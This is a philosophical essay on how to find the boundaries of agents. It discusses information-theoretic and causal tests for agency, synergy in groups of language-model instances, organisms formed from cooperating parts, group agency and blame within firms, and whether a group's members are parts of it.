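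The unit of information is the bit. The uncertainty H of a fair coin toss is one bit, and that of a two-headed coin is zero. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, or H(Y) − H(Y | X). Krakauer and colleagues use three such quantities:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

A*, or organismal individuality, measures how well the system's present state predicts its next state. A, or colonial individuality, measures how much the system's present state adds to that prediction once the environment's state is known. nC measures how much the environment's state adds once the system's state is known. A* and nC sum to all the information that the system and environment together give about the system's next state.

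The differences are easiest to see with a light that is either on or off and an environment that also has two states. Suppose all starting states are equally likely, and in the third row the light has already copied the environment once.

| How the light behaves | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes, while the environment varies at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies an environment that varies at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
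| It copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It switches whenever a randomly varying environment is "on" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the light seems to determine its own future, but only because it already matches its surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues still count this towards organismal individuality, since well-adapted organisms carry a lot of information about where they live. In the fourth row, neither the light nor the environment alone gives any information about the next state, but together they predict it perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes and other collections that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

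They also simulated two units with less extreme behaviour. Three settings controlled how strongly a unit's next state depended on its own last state, on its environment, and on the combination of the two. When the combination had no influence, the organismal and colonial measures identified much the same systems. As its influence grew, organismal individuality remained only in units that depended strongly on their own past, while colonial individuality appeared even where the unit's past and its environment each had a weak influence on their own.

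The measures are less helpful for finding a boundary, because A* and A never fall as the system grows. Suppose a neighbour's washing machine runs through a fixed cycle, and its present state gives two bits of information about its next state. The machine is unrelated to the tidying system, but treating the two as one system raises A* by two bits.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that an exact boundary would require a penalty on size, but someone has to choose that penalty. If adding the contractor raised A* by 0.3 bits, a penalty of 0.2 bits per component would put him inside the system and a penalty of 0.5 bits would leave him out. Minimising nC doesn't solve the problem either, because a system with an nC of zero gets no new information from its surroundings, and most agents need some.

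A high score is also not a sign of agency, because even a clock's present state predicts its next one extremely well. Krakauer and colleagues say that a full account of living individuals also needs a mechanism for correcting errors, but none of their three measures tests for one.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that measuring content also cannot tell two exact copies of an object apart, because their content is the same. Krakauer and colleagues don't face this problem, because they consider one candidate at a time. The 2026 proposal separates individuals by intervention, which means changing things to see what else changes.

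### What would adapt if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also proposes a test that centres on interventions. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

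Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left instead.

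To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a "mechanism", which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice, and the 0.9 belongs to the mechanism for the cheese. The procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether a second mechanism responds. Repeat this for every pair.
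2. For each response, cut off the effects of the variable that responded. If its mechanism still responds, it wasn't responding for the sake of its consequences, so discard the result.
3. Restore those effects, and cut off the effects of the variable whose mechanism you changed. If the response remains, that variable is a goal. If it disappears, the variable was at most a means to something else.
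4. Label the variables that respond to goals as decisions, and assign decisions and goals that are linked in this way to the same agent.

For example, the mouse adapts to changes in the ice, but would stop adapting if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. Its position is therefore a means to its goal of getting the cheese. Like mutual manipulability, the procedure requires experiments on components, but these test how the components respond to changes in what their actions achieve.

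Suppose an engineer applies this test to the tidying system by swapping two wires, so that a command to turn left makes the arm turn right. If the planning program learns from its mistakes, it will start reversing its commands. It would stop adapting to the wiring if the arm's movements no longer affected the floor. The movements are therefore a means to the goal of a clear floor, so the program's commands are decisions.

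A program with fixed rules would keep sending the arm the wrong way, so it would fail the test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat whose heater someone has converted into a cooler. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designer would have built it differently if she had known, so they count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't once its policy stops changing.

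This is a stricter standard than Pettit's, which a fixed program can meet by keeping a map and sending the arm to wherever the cups are. Kenton and colleagues have a good reason for it, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whoever made them. But it would be strange to count a programmer who left the firm years ago as part of the tidying system. It seems better to say that the programmer explains why the system has its goal but isn't part of what pursues it now.

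The arm fails the test whichever program is running. If the engineer moves the bin, the program may send different commands, but the arm converts each command into motion as before. The arm can still be part of the agent, just as a mouse's legs are part of the mouse. The procedure identifies decisions and goals, but it does not determine which other components belong to the agent that has them.

The contractor's case is more informative. If the owner stopped paying him, he would stop coming, so his visits are decisions and his fee is a goal. The program's goal is a clear floor. Because the two goals are different and unlinked, the procedure counts two agents, which agrees with the provisional verdict that he is a separate agent cooperating with the system. But if he worked unpaid because he cared only about the same clear floor, the procedure would merge him with the program. Kenton and colleagues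 report that their method makes this mistake when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, treating them as one agent.

The number of agents also depends on how much detail the model includes. In an actor-critic system, a common design for learning programs, the actor chooses the action that the critic rates most highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the actual reward. A detailed model that includes the critic's ratings contains two agents, neither of which is directly trying to get the reward. A simpler model that omits the ratings contains only one agent, which is directly trying to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

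*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a collective agent when describing its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. To be legitimate, the simpler model has to preserve the causal relationships of the detailed one, so that leaving out the critic's ratings doesn't lead to false predictions. The paper also requires a non-trivial agent's behaviour to differ between at least two sets of circumstances, because anything "maximises" a goal that gives every outcome the same score.

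*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the original test for giving different results on essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead. This would avoid a sharp division between agents and other things, but someone would still have to choose what to measure.

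### What components reveal only together

Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, connected so that the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. If X and Y are the positions of the switches and L is the state of the lamp, then

I(X; L) = 0 bits

I(Y; L) = 0 bits

I(X, Y; L) = 1 bit

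When switches at the top and bottom of a staircase control the same lamp, someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both can. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Information that components carry only jointly is called synergy. Redundancy is information that each component carries separately, as when two thermometers in one room show the same temperature. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, also compares wholes with their parts.

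In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten instances of the language model GPT-4.1. Each instance proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The instances did not know the size of their group or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low, so they can keep missing the target if they all react in the same way. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, and if they all then lower their guesses by 5, it will be too low again.

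Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the instances received only the rules. In the second, each instance also received a persona with details such as an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other instances might do.

One of his measures compares the group with its members:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

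Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far instance k's guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive result means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the separate guesses' contributions does. The measure can miss synergy because it subtracts redundant information once for every instance that carries it.

The result was significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of groups, no more than chance would ordinarily produce. But when Riedl combined the evidence from all the groups, it was extremely strong, with p below 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition. A more conservative analysis also gave positive results in all three conditions, although the evidence was weakest for the groups that had to think about others (p = 0.02). Riedl also found synergy in every condition using a separate measure, based on how well pairs of instances jointly predict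 their own next guesses. The experiment as a whole therefore provides good evidence of synergy, but a single group's record would rarely be enough to show that the group had any.

The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on alignment. The combined guesses of three instances reliably predicted the group's next error only in that condition. But three instances predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups to pairwise alignment rather than three-way synergy. Instances in these groups also differed from one another in more consistent ways, as if they had taken on roles.

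None of this made the groups significantly more successful. The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that groups need both a common direction and complementary roles. That is plausible, but the result comes from one game, and Riedl notes that synergy, redundancy and performance develop together and are hard to separate. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may coordinate differently.

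Synergy does not show that a group has a shared goal. The two switches on the staircase have maximal synergy but no goal. In Riedl's experiment, the groups that received only the rules had synergy but little alignment. A group can also have a shared goal without synergy. If Ruth, Owen and Nadia always agreed about their footbridge, their votes would be redundant, because any one of them would reveal the trust's decision, but the trust would still have its goal.

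Riedl gave every instance the goal of reaching the target number, so each group had ten members with the same goal. The measures of synergy cannot show whether the group also had a goal of its own. Secretly counting one instance's guess twice to see whether the others compensated would not settle this either, because each instance would adjust anyway on hearing that the total was too high. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property of how parts relate to wholes, and warns against treating it as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

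### Whether there is one correct boundary

All four methods require the user to make choices. A search for blankets begins with a list of variables, and Krakauer's measures also need a time step and a penalty on size. Riedl had to choose what to predict, and chose the group's error. In the causal test, leaving out a variable can change the roles assigned to the others. If the model of the mouse omitted the cheese, the procedure could label the mouse's position as its goal.

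Abel and colleagues use this last point to support their claim that agency depends on a frame of reference. A frame includes a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting, so Pettit's and Kenton's conflicting descriptions of the fixed tidying program can both be true. The program adapts by Pettit's standard, because it sends the arm to a different place when the cup is somewhere else, but not by Kenton's, because its rule for choosing where to send the arm stays the same.

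This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find an agent's boundary mathematically from data alone, but it does not make every boundary equally good. Once the engineer has chosen her variables and swapped the wires, whether the program reverses its commands is a fact she can be wrong about. A choice of frame can also be better or worse for a given purpose. The cup and the arm's movement have a Markov blanket, but treating them as an agent would not help anyone predict what will happen when the owner moves the bin.

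In physics, two observers moving at different speeds disagree about how fast a train is going, but they can convert one measurement into the other, and they agree on some other quantities. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame precisely, so there are no comparable rules for converting between frames when describing agency. If someone found such rules, we could ask which boundaries stay the same under every reasonable change of frame.

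Until then, it makes sense to say what a boundary is for before asking where it lies. An engineer who wants to know why the system keeps missing cups should draw the line around the camera, program and arm. If she wants to know what would change after the council bans plastic cups, she should probably include the owner, who can have the program rewritten. The two boundaries serve different purposes, so she doesn't have to decide which is the real one.

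## Agents that are parts of larger agents

A boundary around the cleaning firm includes the contractor, who wants to be paid and to finish early. If the firm is an agent, he is an agent inside another agent, unless joining the firm somehow ended his own agency. Biology is a good place to start asking whether the parts of a larger agent are still agents, because independent organisms have joined together many times and biologists know a good deal about what happened to them.

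### How organisms became parts

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described transitions after which things that had once reproduced alone could reproduce only as parts of something larger. Bacteria that settled inside other cells more than a billion years ago became mitochondria, which release energy from food. Single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. *Human societal development* suggests that the ants in a colony are like cells that can walk around.

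A cell in such a group can exploit the others by taking more than its share and dividing faster. *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* (Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky, 2008) identifies two conflicts that a new group must settle, one over who gets the resources and the other over whose genes enter the germ line (the cells that become eggs and sperm).

In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann distinguish two ways that units can form a larger organism while limiting conflict among themselves. In a fraternal transition, similar units join, such as the cells of an animal. Most of them can give up reproducing because the few that do reproduce are relatives carrying the same genes. In an egalitarian transition, unlike partners join, such as the ancestor of mitochondria and its host cell. Each has an ability that the other lacks, and both continue to reproduce. Their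 dependence on each other limits the conflict between them.

Components have kept very different amounts of independence. The ancestors of mitochondria probably had thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37 and relies on the cell's nucleus for nearly all its proteins. But a white blood cell follows a bacterium's chemical trail and turns when the bacterium turns. The Brains Blog's *The social organism* describes how an old picture of the body as a society of cells gave way in the twentieth century to a picture of the cell as a factory serving the body. The factory picture suits the mitochondrion, but the white blood cell tracks a target, so it has a fair claim to be an agent by Pettit's low standard, and a honeybee scout has a stronger one. So losing the ability to reproduce alone is not the same as losing agency.

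### Cooperation and conflict

Queller and Strassmann (2009) propose in *Beyond society* that an organism is a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously. They measure cooperation and conflict separately, because a group can have a lot of both.

| Group | Cooperation | Conflict | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | High | Low | Organism |
| Honeybee or ant colony | High | Low | Organism |
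| Human city | High | High | Society |
| Clone of ordinary aphids | Low | Low | Simple group |
| Lion and gazelle | Low | High | Competitors |

Their chart includes the mouse and the honeybee colony but not the human body or the ant colony, which seem to belong beside them. Ant colonies vary, though, and those of some species without a distinct queen are closer to societies because workers fight over which of them will lay eggs.

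The scores are for actual conflict, which can be low even when the parts have reason to fight. Male honeybees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Her relatedness to her own son is 0.5, and to a son of the queen 0.25. If the queen has mated equally with n males, the worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4n)

If a honeybee queen mates with ten males, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons averages 0.15, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons. Each worker would spread her genes best through her own sons, but she does better if the other workers raise the queen's sons than if they raise one another's. Francis Ratnieks showed in 1988 that this is true whenever the queen mates with more than two males. Honeybee workers do eat eggs that other workers lay, which limits conflict within the colony.

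Cooperation in a city is very high, since almost nobody grows their own food or digs their own well. But people also sue, rob and outbid one another, and they have children of their own. Since the 1990s, some scientists have suggested that humanity is going through a transition like the one that produced insect colonies. By Queller and Strassmann's measures, conflict among people would have to fall a great deal before humanity completed that transition.

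*Beyond society* also drops the familiar requirements that an organism's parts touch, be close relatives or belong to the same species. A group also need not be an organism all the time. Microbes that usually compete can join together when they are starving and build a fruiting body, from which some of them disperse and survive. *Contextual organismality* uses this case to argue that biologists should ask both whether and when a group acts as an organism.

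These measures do not show whether a group is an agent or whether its parts are. Ruth, Owen and Nadia could loathe one another and still run a trust with a consistent policy on its footbridge, and a city with a lot of conflict can act through its council. Conflict is good evidence that the parts have separate aims, but its absence may only mean that their aims agree.

### When cells stop serving the body

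Cancer cells come back into conflict with the rest of the body. They keep dividing when signals from their neighbours would normally stop them, and they use nutrients that other tissues need. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, explains this as a change in the size of the self the cells belong to.

Levin, a developmental biologist, defines a self by the goals it can pursue. Its boundary encloses the events, in space and time, that it can measure, model and try to affect, a region he calls its "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's cone is tiny because it responds to nearby chemicals over short periods, whereas a person can save for a pension thirty years away. Levin uses "goal" roughly as an engineer would when describing a thermostat, and he leaves consciousness almost entirely aside.

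He argues that a body has goals too large for any one of its cells. When experimenters put the eyes and jaws of tadpoles in abnormal positions, the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. Tails grafted onto the sides of salamanders slowly became limbs. Cells can also share a decision. If experimenters disrupt the signals that distinguish left from right in an embryo, a whole region becomes left or right at random, rather than a speckled mixture of both.

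Levin's proposed mechanism is electrical. Cells exchange charged particles and small molecules through channels called gap junctions, and *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes how these links let a tissue sense and act over greater distances than one cell could. If the links fail, the boundary of the self shrinks. On this view, a cancer cell treats the rest of the body as its surroundings because its self is smaller than a healthy cell's, not because it is more selfish.

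This suggests that changing the electrical signals might restrain a tumour without killing its cells or repairing their genes. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin reported some support for this in tadpoles carrying cancer-causing genes. Fewer tumour-like growths formed when the researchers made the voltage inside the cells more negative.

The usual explanation of cancer does not refer to selves. Peter Nowell proposed in 1976 that tumours evolve as mutations arise, cells that divide faster leave more descendants, and further mutations accumulate among those descendants. The tadpole experiment shows that a mutation's effects can depend on a cell's electrical state, but a biologist can accept this and still describe the whole process in chemical terms. Levin would not object, because he judges a description of cells by whether it leads to better predictions and experiments. He therefore needs results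 that the chemical description would not have suggested.

There is also evidence that connection isn't enough to make cells part of one self. In 2016 Qing Chen and colleagues found that breast and lung cancer cells that had spread to the brain formed gap junctions with healthy brain cells, and that these links helped the tumours grow. Levin could reasonably reply that being one self depends on the information passing through the links, but then we can't find the boundary of a self by counting gap junctions.

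A more general problem is that Levin draws a self's boundary around what it is concerned with, which may include things that aren't part of it. A doctor who monitors a patient's blood sugar and adjusts his insulin can measure, model and affect events in his body, so his pancreas is inside her light cone even though it isn't part of her. We can therefore use the definition to compare the scale of a cell's goals with that of a body's goals, but we need another test to determine which cells make up the body.

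### Rovane's argument

Nobody can ask a cell whose goals it is serving. People can say why they are doing something, and the philosopher Carol Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, puts this ability to reason at the centre of her account. Her argument goes as follows:

1. An agent is committed to rational unity. It tries to remove conflicts among its beliefs, accept what follows from them, rank its options consistently, and do what all its thoughts taken together favour.
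2. Wherever there is such a commitment, there is an agent. Adding a soul or a natural kind explains nothing, since the commitment would still have to exist in the agent's thoughts.
3. Nobody is born with this commitment. Human beings are born with the capacity to reason, and they begin to unify their thoughts when they take up projects that require it, such as training as a dancer or saving for something expensive.
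4. Some projects require unity across a whole human life, some across only part of one, and some across the thoughts of several people.
5. So an agent can be the size of a human being, or smaller, or larger.
6. When people form a group agent, some of the thinking in their heads belongs to the group's deliberation. The rest, if it is unified, belongs to agents somewhat smaller than human beings.

Rovane calls the result "rational fragmentation". She does not regard it as a fault, because each of the agents involved may be perfectly rational.

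The main example in Rovane's *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) is her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. She thought a dissertation was enough. Different colleagues wanted logic, history, examinations and one or two foreign languages. If they had just voted, the only honest answer to a student who asked why would have been that a majority had voted that way, for various reasons.

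So the department weighed all the considerations together. For instance, students ought to be able to read philosophy that isn't in English, but a low standard would be of little use and a high one would take years from their other work. No member would have started from all of these considerations on their own. Rovane says that while she helped weigh them, part of the thinking in her head was the department's and "literally not mine".

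Rovane's standard is more demanding than List and Pettit's. The village trust votes on premises and derives its conclusion without weighing the trustees' reasons together, so by her standard it is less clearly an agent. List and Pettit also regard the members of a group as natural persons who remain whole agents whatever groups they join, and Rovane disagrees. She allows one clear exception to fragmentation, which she takes from Rousseau. If a state existed only to protect the life and liberty of each citizen, and each citizen supported it for that reason, the same reasoning could belong both to the state and to every citizen.

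Christine Korsgaard, who also thinks that agents have to create their own unity, objects to step 4 on the grounds that a human being has only one body to act with and so has to be one agent at any given time. Rovane answers that coordinating a body is different from unifying one's reasons. Other animals coordinate their movements without reflecting on reasons, and people whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated largely do the same. This reply is fair for walking and reaching, but it is less convincing when two projects need the same pair of hands at the same time, because something then has to settle which project gets them.

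### An employee who disagrees

Suppose the cleaning firm takes on a primary school. The staff meet to decide what the tidying system should do with things the children leave on the floor. Leila, who programs it, wants it to put drawings aside. Her colleagues mention the cost of sorting and the school's complaints about clutter. After weighing all this, the firm decides the system will bin whatever is on the floor at six o'clock. Leila still thinks this is wrong, but she writes the program.

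On Rovane's view, the reasoning that went into the program belongs to the firm, while the belief that the policy is wrong belongs to a smaller agent in the same head. This explains how Leila can reason carefully from a policy she rejects without contradicting herself. A simpler explanation is that she is one agent who opposes the policy but also has reasons to carry it out. For example, she needs the job and thinks the firm should be able to rely on its decisions.

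One evening, a few minutes before six, she sees a child's hearing aid on the camera feed. To decide whether to stop the machine, she has to weigh the child's need against the firm's policy and the risk to her job. This brings together the thoughts that Rovane assigns to different agents.

Rovane could say that the smaller agent is only deciding whether to keep helping the firm. She points out that a parent can help a child master ballet without having any reason to master it herself. But if stopping the machine would be the smaller agent's action, writing the program was too, since Leila could also have refused to write it. The same keystrokes would then belong to both Leila and the firm. Rovane is right that it isn't "straightforward" to assign thoughts and actions to two agents at once, but she doesn't show that it is impossible.

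Leila's presence at the meeting also matters. If a manager had sent her the policy in an email, she would have taken no part in the firm's deliberation, and her position would be more like that of the contractor, who is paid to do a job. Most employees of large firms are in this position most of the time. Even if Rovane is right about philosophy departments, her argument gives little reason to think that ordinary employment breaks people into smaller agents.

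Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, argues that members can remain agents even in a much closer union. Alfie and Bettie are an imaginary couple whose brain implants let each directly revise the other's thoughts and move the other's body. They have stopped thinking in terms of "I". Bettie thinks "we don't need bread", Alfie corrects the thought, and Alfie's body, which is nearer the shop, goes to get some. We can describe these events accurately as the work of two agents or as the work of one couple.

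Roelofs accepts for the sake of argument that having a point of view makes something an agent, but adds that one point of view can be part of another. In a couple, Alfie and Bettie, the thoughts in Alfie's brain might still affect one another faster and more reliably than they affect Bettie's thoughts. If Alfie jumps to conclusions, Bettie likes to be certain, and the couple buys bread it already has, the best explanation may be that Alfie decided too quickly. That explanation treats him as an agent within the couple.

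Rovane could object that we count agents to know whom we can talk to, and nobody can talk to Alfie without involving Bettie. Roelofs replies that we also use the concept of an agent to explain what happens. This dispute makes Alfie and Bettie a difficult case, but Leila is a single agent for both purposes, even while she works for the firm. Her thoughts are much more closely connected with one another than with her colleagues' thoughts, and anyone can take her aside and ask why she wrote the program. Whether a conscious whole could have conscious parts is a separate question.

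### Who is to blame

If Leila's programming was literally the firm's action and not hers, it is hard to see how anyone could blame her when the machine throws away the hearing aid. The dispute about agents therefore affects whether blaming a group adds to its members' blame or replaces it.

List and Pettit hold a group agent responsible in its own right if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they assess the group's responsibility by its own attitudes, which may differ from those of its members.

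The condition about control is the hardest to meet, because the firm can act only through people who control their own actions. List and Pettit compare this to water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule may crack the glass, but the boiling ensured that some molecule would. Similarly, Leila controlled whether she wrote the program, but the manager would have asked somebody else if she had refused, so the firm controlled whether anyone wrote it. Two people who commit a robbery together can each be fully to blame, so blaming the firm needn't reduce Leila's blame.

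Rovane has three objections to the idea that members should take responsibility for their own contributions and withdraw when the group behaves badly:

- Withdrawing often leaves the group able to go on as before.
- What the group does expresses its own point of view and not any member's, so a focus on members misses the agent that is really responsible.
- No member has control over what the group does.

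These are good reasons to blame groups, but they don't excuse members. Leila's resignation might not save a single hearing aid, but she would still have been wrong to start the machine after seeing one. She could decide whether to start it without having any control over the policy.

Manuel Velasquez takes the opposite view in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He argues that an agent is morally responsible only for acts it intends and carries out by directly controlling its own body. In a company, only people meet this condition, so he concludes that all the blame belongs to them. But people are also responsible for what they get others to do, such as when a man hires an arsonist. Velasquez could reply that the man is responsible because of his own bodily act of hiring, and ask what bodily act of the firm corresponds to it. The answer depends on whether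 a group can act through its members' bodies, which is already the point in dispute about group agents.

A stronger reason to blame groups comes from cases where blaming only the members seems to leave some of the responsibility unassigned. Suppose the firm's three directors had voted on each of the policy's premises separately and, because of the discursive dilemma, adopted a policy that each of them opposed. Each can say that he voted against a necessary premise, but that is a weak excuse, because they chose the procedure, saw the result and could have reconsidered it.

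It is harder to find someone to blame when knowledge is scattered. A receptionist at the firm hears that a pupil keeps losing something small and expensive. A driver hears that the pupil wears a hearing aid. Leila knows that the machine bins small objects. None of them has reason to tell the others, but anyone who knew all three facts would have seen the risk. If a manager should have set up a better way to share information, that manager is to blame. If the firm grew so gradually that nobody ever had that duty, then either the firm is to blame or nobody is. Someone who denies that firms are agents can accept that it was bad luck. List and Pettit can say that the firm failed to use evidence it had, and demand that it change.

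Real cases are usually less clear-cut. List and Pettit discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and no officer checked. Managers had earlier dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company, but a prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990 because English law then required that a senior individual be personally guilty of the offence. Several individuals were at fault, but the case still supports List and Pettit's view, because adding up the individual lapses does not fully describe a company that let such lapses go uncorrected.

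Critics often point out that fining a company may harm shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. Fining a parent may likewise harm her children, even when she is to blame. This harm is a reason to choose penalties carefully, but it doesn't show that the company was blameless.

### Acting inside a group agent

*Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* examines what it is like to act as part of a group agent. Its main example is Kira, an invented employee in a state university's diversity office whose story combines the experiences of several real people. After someone paints racist messages on a monument, and while politicians are threatening the office's funding, the university announces minor cuts and a "Day of Diversity". Kira cares about the office's aims, but she spends her days answering emails and attending meetings. She signs the memorandum introducing a new policy and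 knows that she helped to cause it, but she doesn't feel that she adopted it.

The paper calls this feeling alienation and attributes it to a mismatch between what someone does and what she judges worth doing. It contrasts Kira's experience with joint actions such as dancing or cooking dinner together, which people often experience as extending what they can do. A group agent's goals are often hard for its members to see and harder to revise. They are also simple, because combining many people's attitudes usually requires clear yes-or-no propositions. For example, Kira's understanding of why diversity matters can deepen as she works, but the university can only adopt or reject a measure.

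That explanation fits voting groups better than deliberating groups such as Rovane's department, whose members could weigh reasons and change their minds about what mattered. It is also unclear how much of Kira's discomfort comes from belonging to a group agent, since someone who answers emails all day for a self-employed plumber might feel much the same. A single composite story can't separate the effect of belonging to a group agent from the effect of the work itself. A better test would compare people who do similar work but differ in how much say they have in their organisation's goals.

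Such a comparison would also bear on Leila. The paper suggests that the healthiest group agents are those that resemble joint action for their members, so having a real part in the decision should make the result feel more like her own. Rovane holds that taking part in the decision makes some of Leila's thinking the firm's and not hers. Both claims can be true, because Rovane distinguishes the consciousness in which a thought occurs from the agent it belongs to. But if people who help decide a policy readily defend it as theirs, and feel guilty when it does harm, it is harder to maintain that a different agent made the decision.

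## Membership, and staying the same agent as parts change

If Leila is part of the cleaning firm and her kidneys are part of Leila, then her kidneys seem to be part of the firm. That sounds wrong, but it is hard to say why. Whether they are part of the firm affects whether a claim about "every part" of a group agent covers its members' kidneys.

### The judge's kidney

Philosophers usually discuss this puzzle with a court as the example. Three statements each seem true, but they can't all be:

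1. A judge's kidney is part of the judge, and the judge is part of the court.
2. Parthood is transitive, which means that a part of a part is also part of the whole.
3. The kidney is not part of the court.

In *Social wholes and parts*, David-Hillel Ruben (1983) rejects statement 1 because he holds that people are never parts of social groups. In his view, a judge is a member of the court, and membership is a different relation from parthood, so it doesn't follow that the judge's kidney is part of the court.

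Ruben also argued from location that members are not parts of their group, and Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, illustrates the argument with an Oxford college. If all the fellows of All Souls go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford, so they seem not to be parts of it. Fine answers that the fellows and the building are both parts of the college, but only the building determines where it is. A sports team, by contrast, goes wherever its players go. If Fine is right, a group's location is no reason to deny that its members are parts.

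Some philosophers reject statement 2 because they think that being a part always involves having a function in the whole. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but it sounds odd to call the handle part of the house. Varzi (2006), in *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood*, replies that parthood itself is transitive and only functional parthood isn't. Adapting an analysis by Ingvar Johansson, he defines functional parthood roughly like this:

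F(x, y) = P(x, y) and, for some z, M(x, y, z)

A part of a part need not have a function in the whole. P(x, y) means that x is part of y, and M(x, y, z) means that acting on x affects z in a way relevant to x's function in y. Pushing a door's handle moves its panel, which is relevant to the handle's function in the door, but it doesn't follow that the handle has a function in the house. Similarly, a kidney has a function in the judge and the judge has one in the court, but the kidney has none in the court. Parthood with an added condition like M is therefore not always transitive. It stays transitive if the condition concerns only the part itself, such as being made of brass, since a brass part of a part is still a brass part of the whole.

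Katherine Hawley, in *Social Mereology*, rejects statement 3. She thinks the US Supreme Court, which has nine justices, most plausibly has eighteen arms as parts. An arm or a kidney has no vote, but this shows only that it isn't a member. In the same way, a dog's organs are only some of its parts. We ask physiologists which parts are organs, and Hawley says we should ask constitutional lawyers which parts of a court are members. The rules vary between groups. For example, university departments can join the Institute of Philosophy in London, but under its rules their staff do not automatically become members too.

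| View | Is the judge part of the court? | Is the kidney? | What "every part of the court" covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben | No, only a member | No | No people and no organs |
| Functional parthood | Yes | No | Judges, and anything else with a function in the court |
| Hawley | Yes | Yes | Judges, their organs and their cells |

On Ruben's view, the claim that every part of a group agent is itself an agent doesn't apply to a court's judges. If parts are functional parts, the claim is false of any court whose recording equipment has a function in its work, and on Hawley's view the judges' kidneys are enough to make it false. The claim that every member is an agent is much more plausible. A claim about every component, meaning everything that contributes causally, covers the kidneys on all three views, because a judge whose kidneys fail can't hear cases.

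Hawley's solution is attractive because it keeps a simple account of parthood and explains why the kidney seems not to belong. But it leaves open what members of different groups have in common. Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, counts a part as a member exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The part is itself an agent.
- Someone or something has appropriately designated it to contribute to the group's functioning.

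Both conditions are needed. Strohmaier thinks nine stones would not be members of a group even if Congress changed the law to make them the justices of the Supreme Court. Contributing without being designated isn't enough either, since your hand contributes to a reading group when it holds the door open but isn't a member of the group. Under this definition, the firm's camera can be a part but not a member, while Leila can be both.

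### One set of people, two groups

Even a complete list of members may not tell us which group we are talking about. In an example by Gabriel Uzquiano, the Senate appoints all the Supreme Court justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. The court may be in session when the committee isn't, and only the court can interpret the constitution. If each group were simply its members, the court and the committee would be the same thing, which could then be in session and not in session at once.

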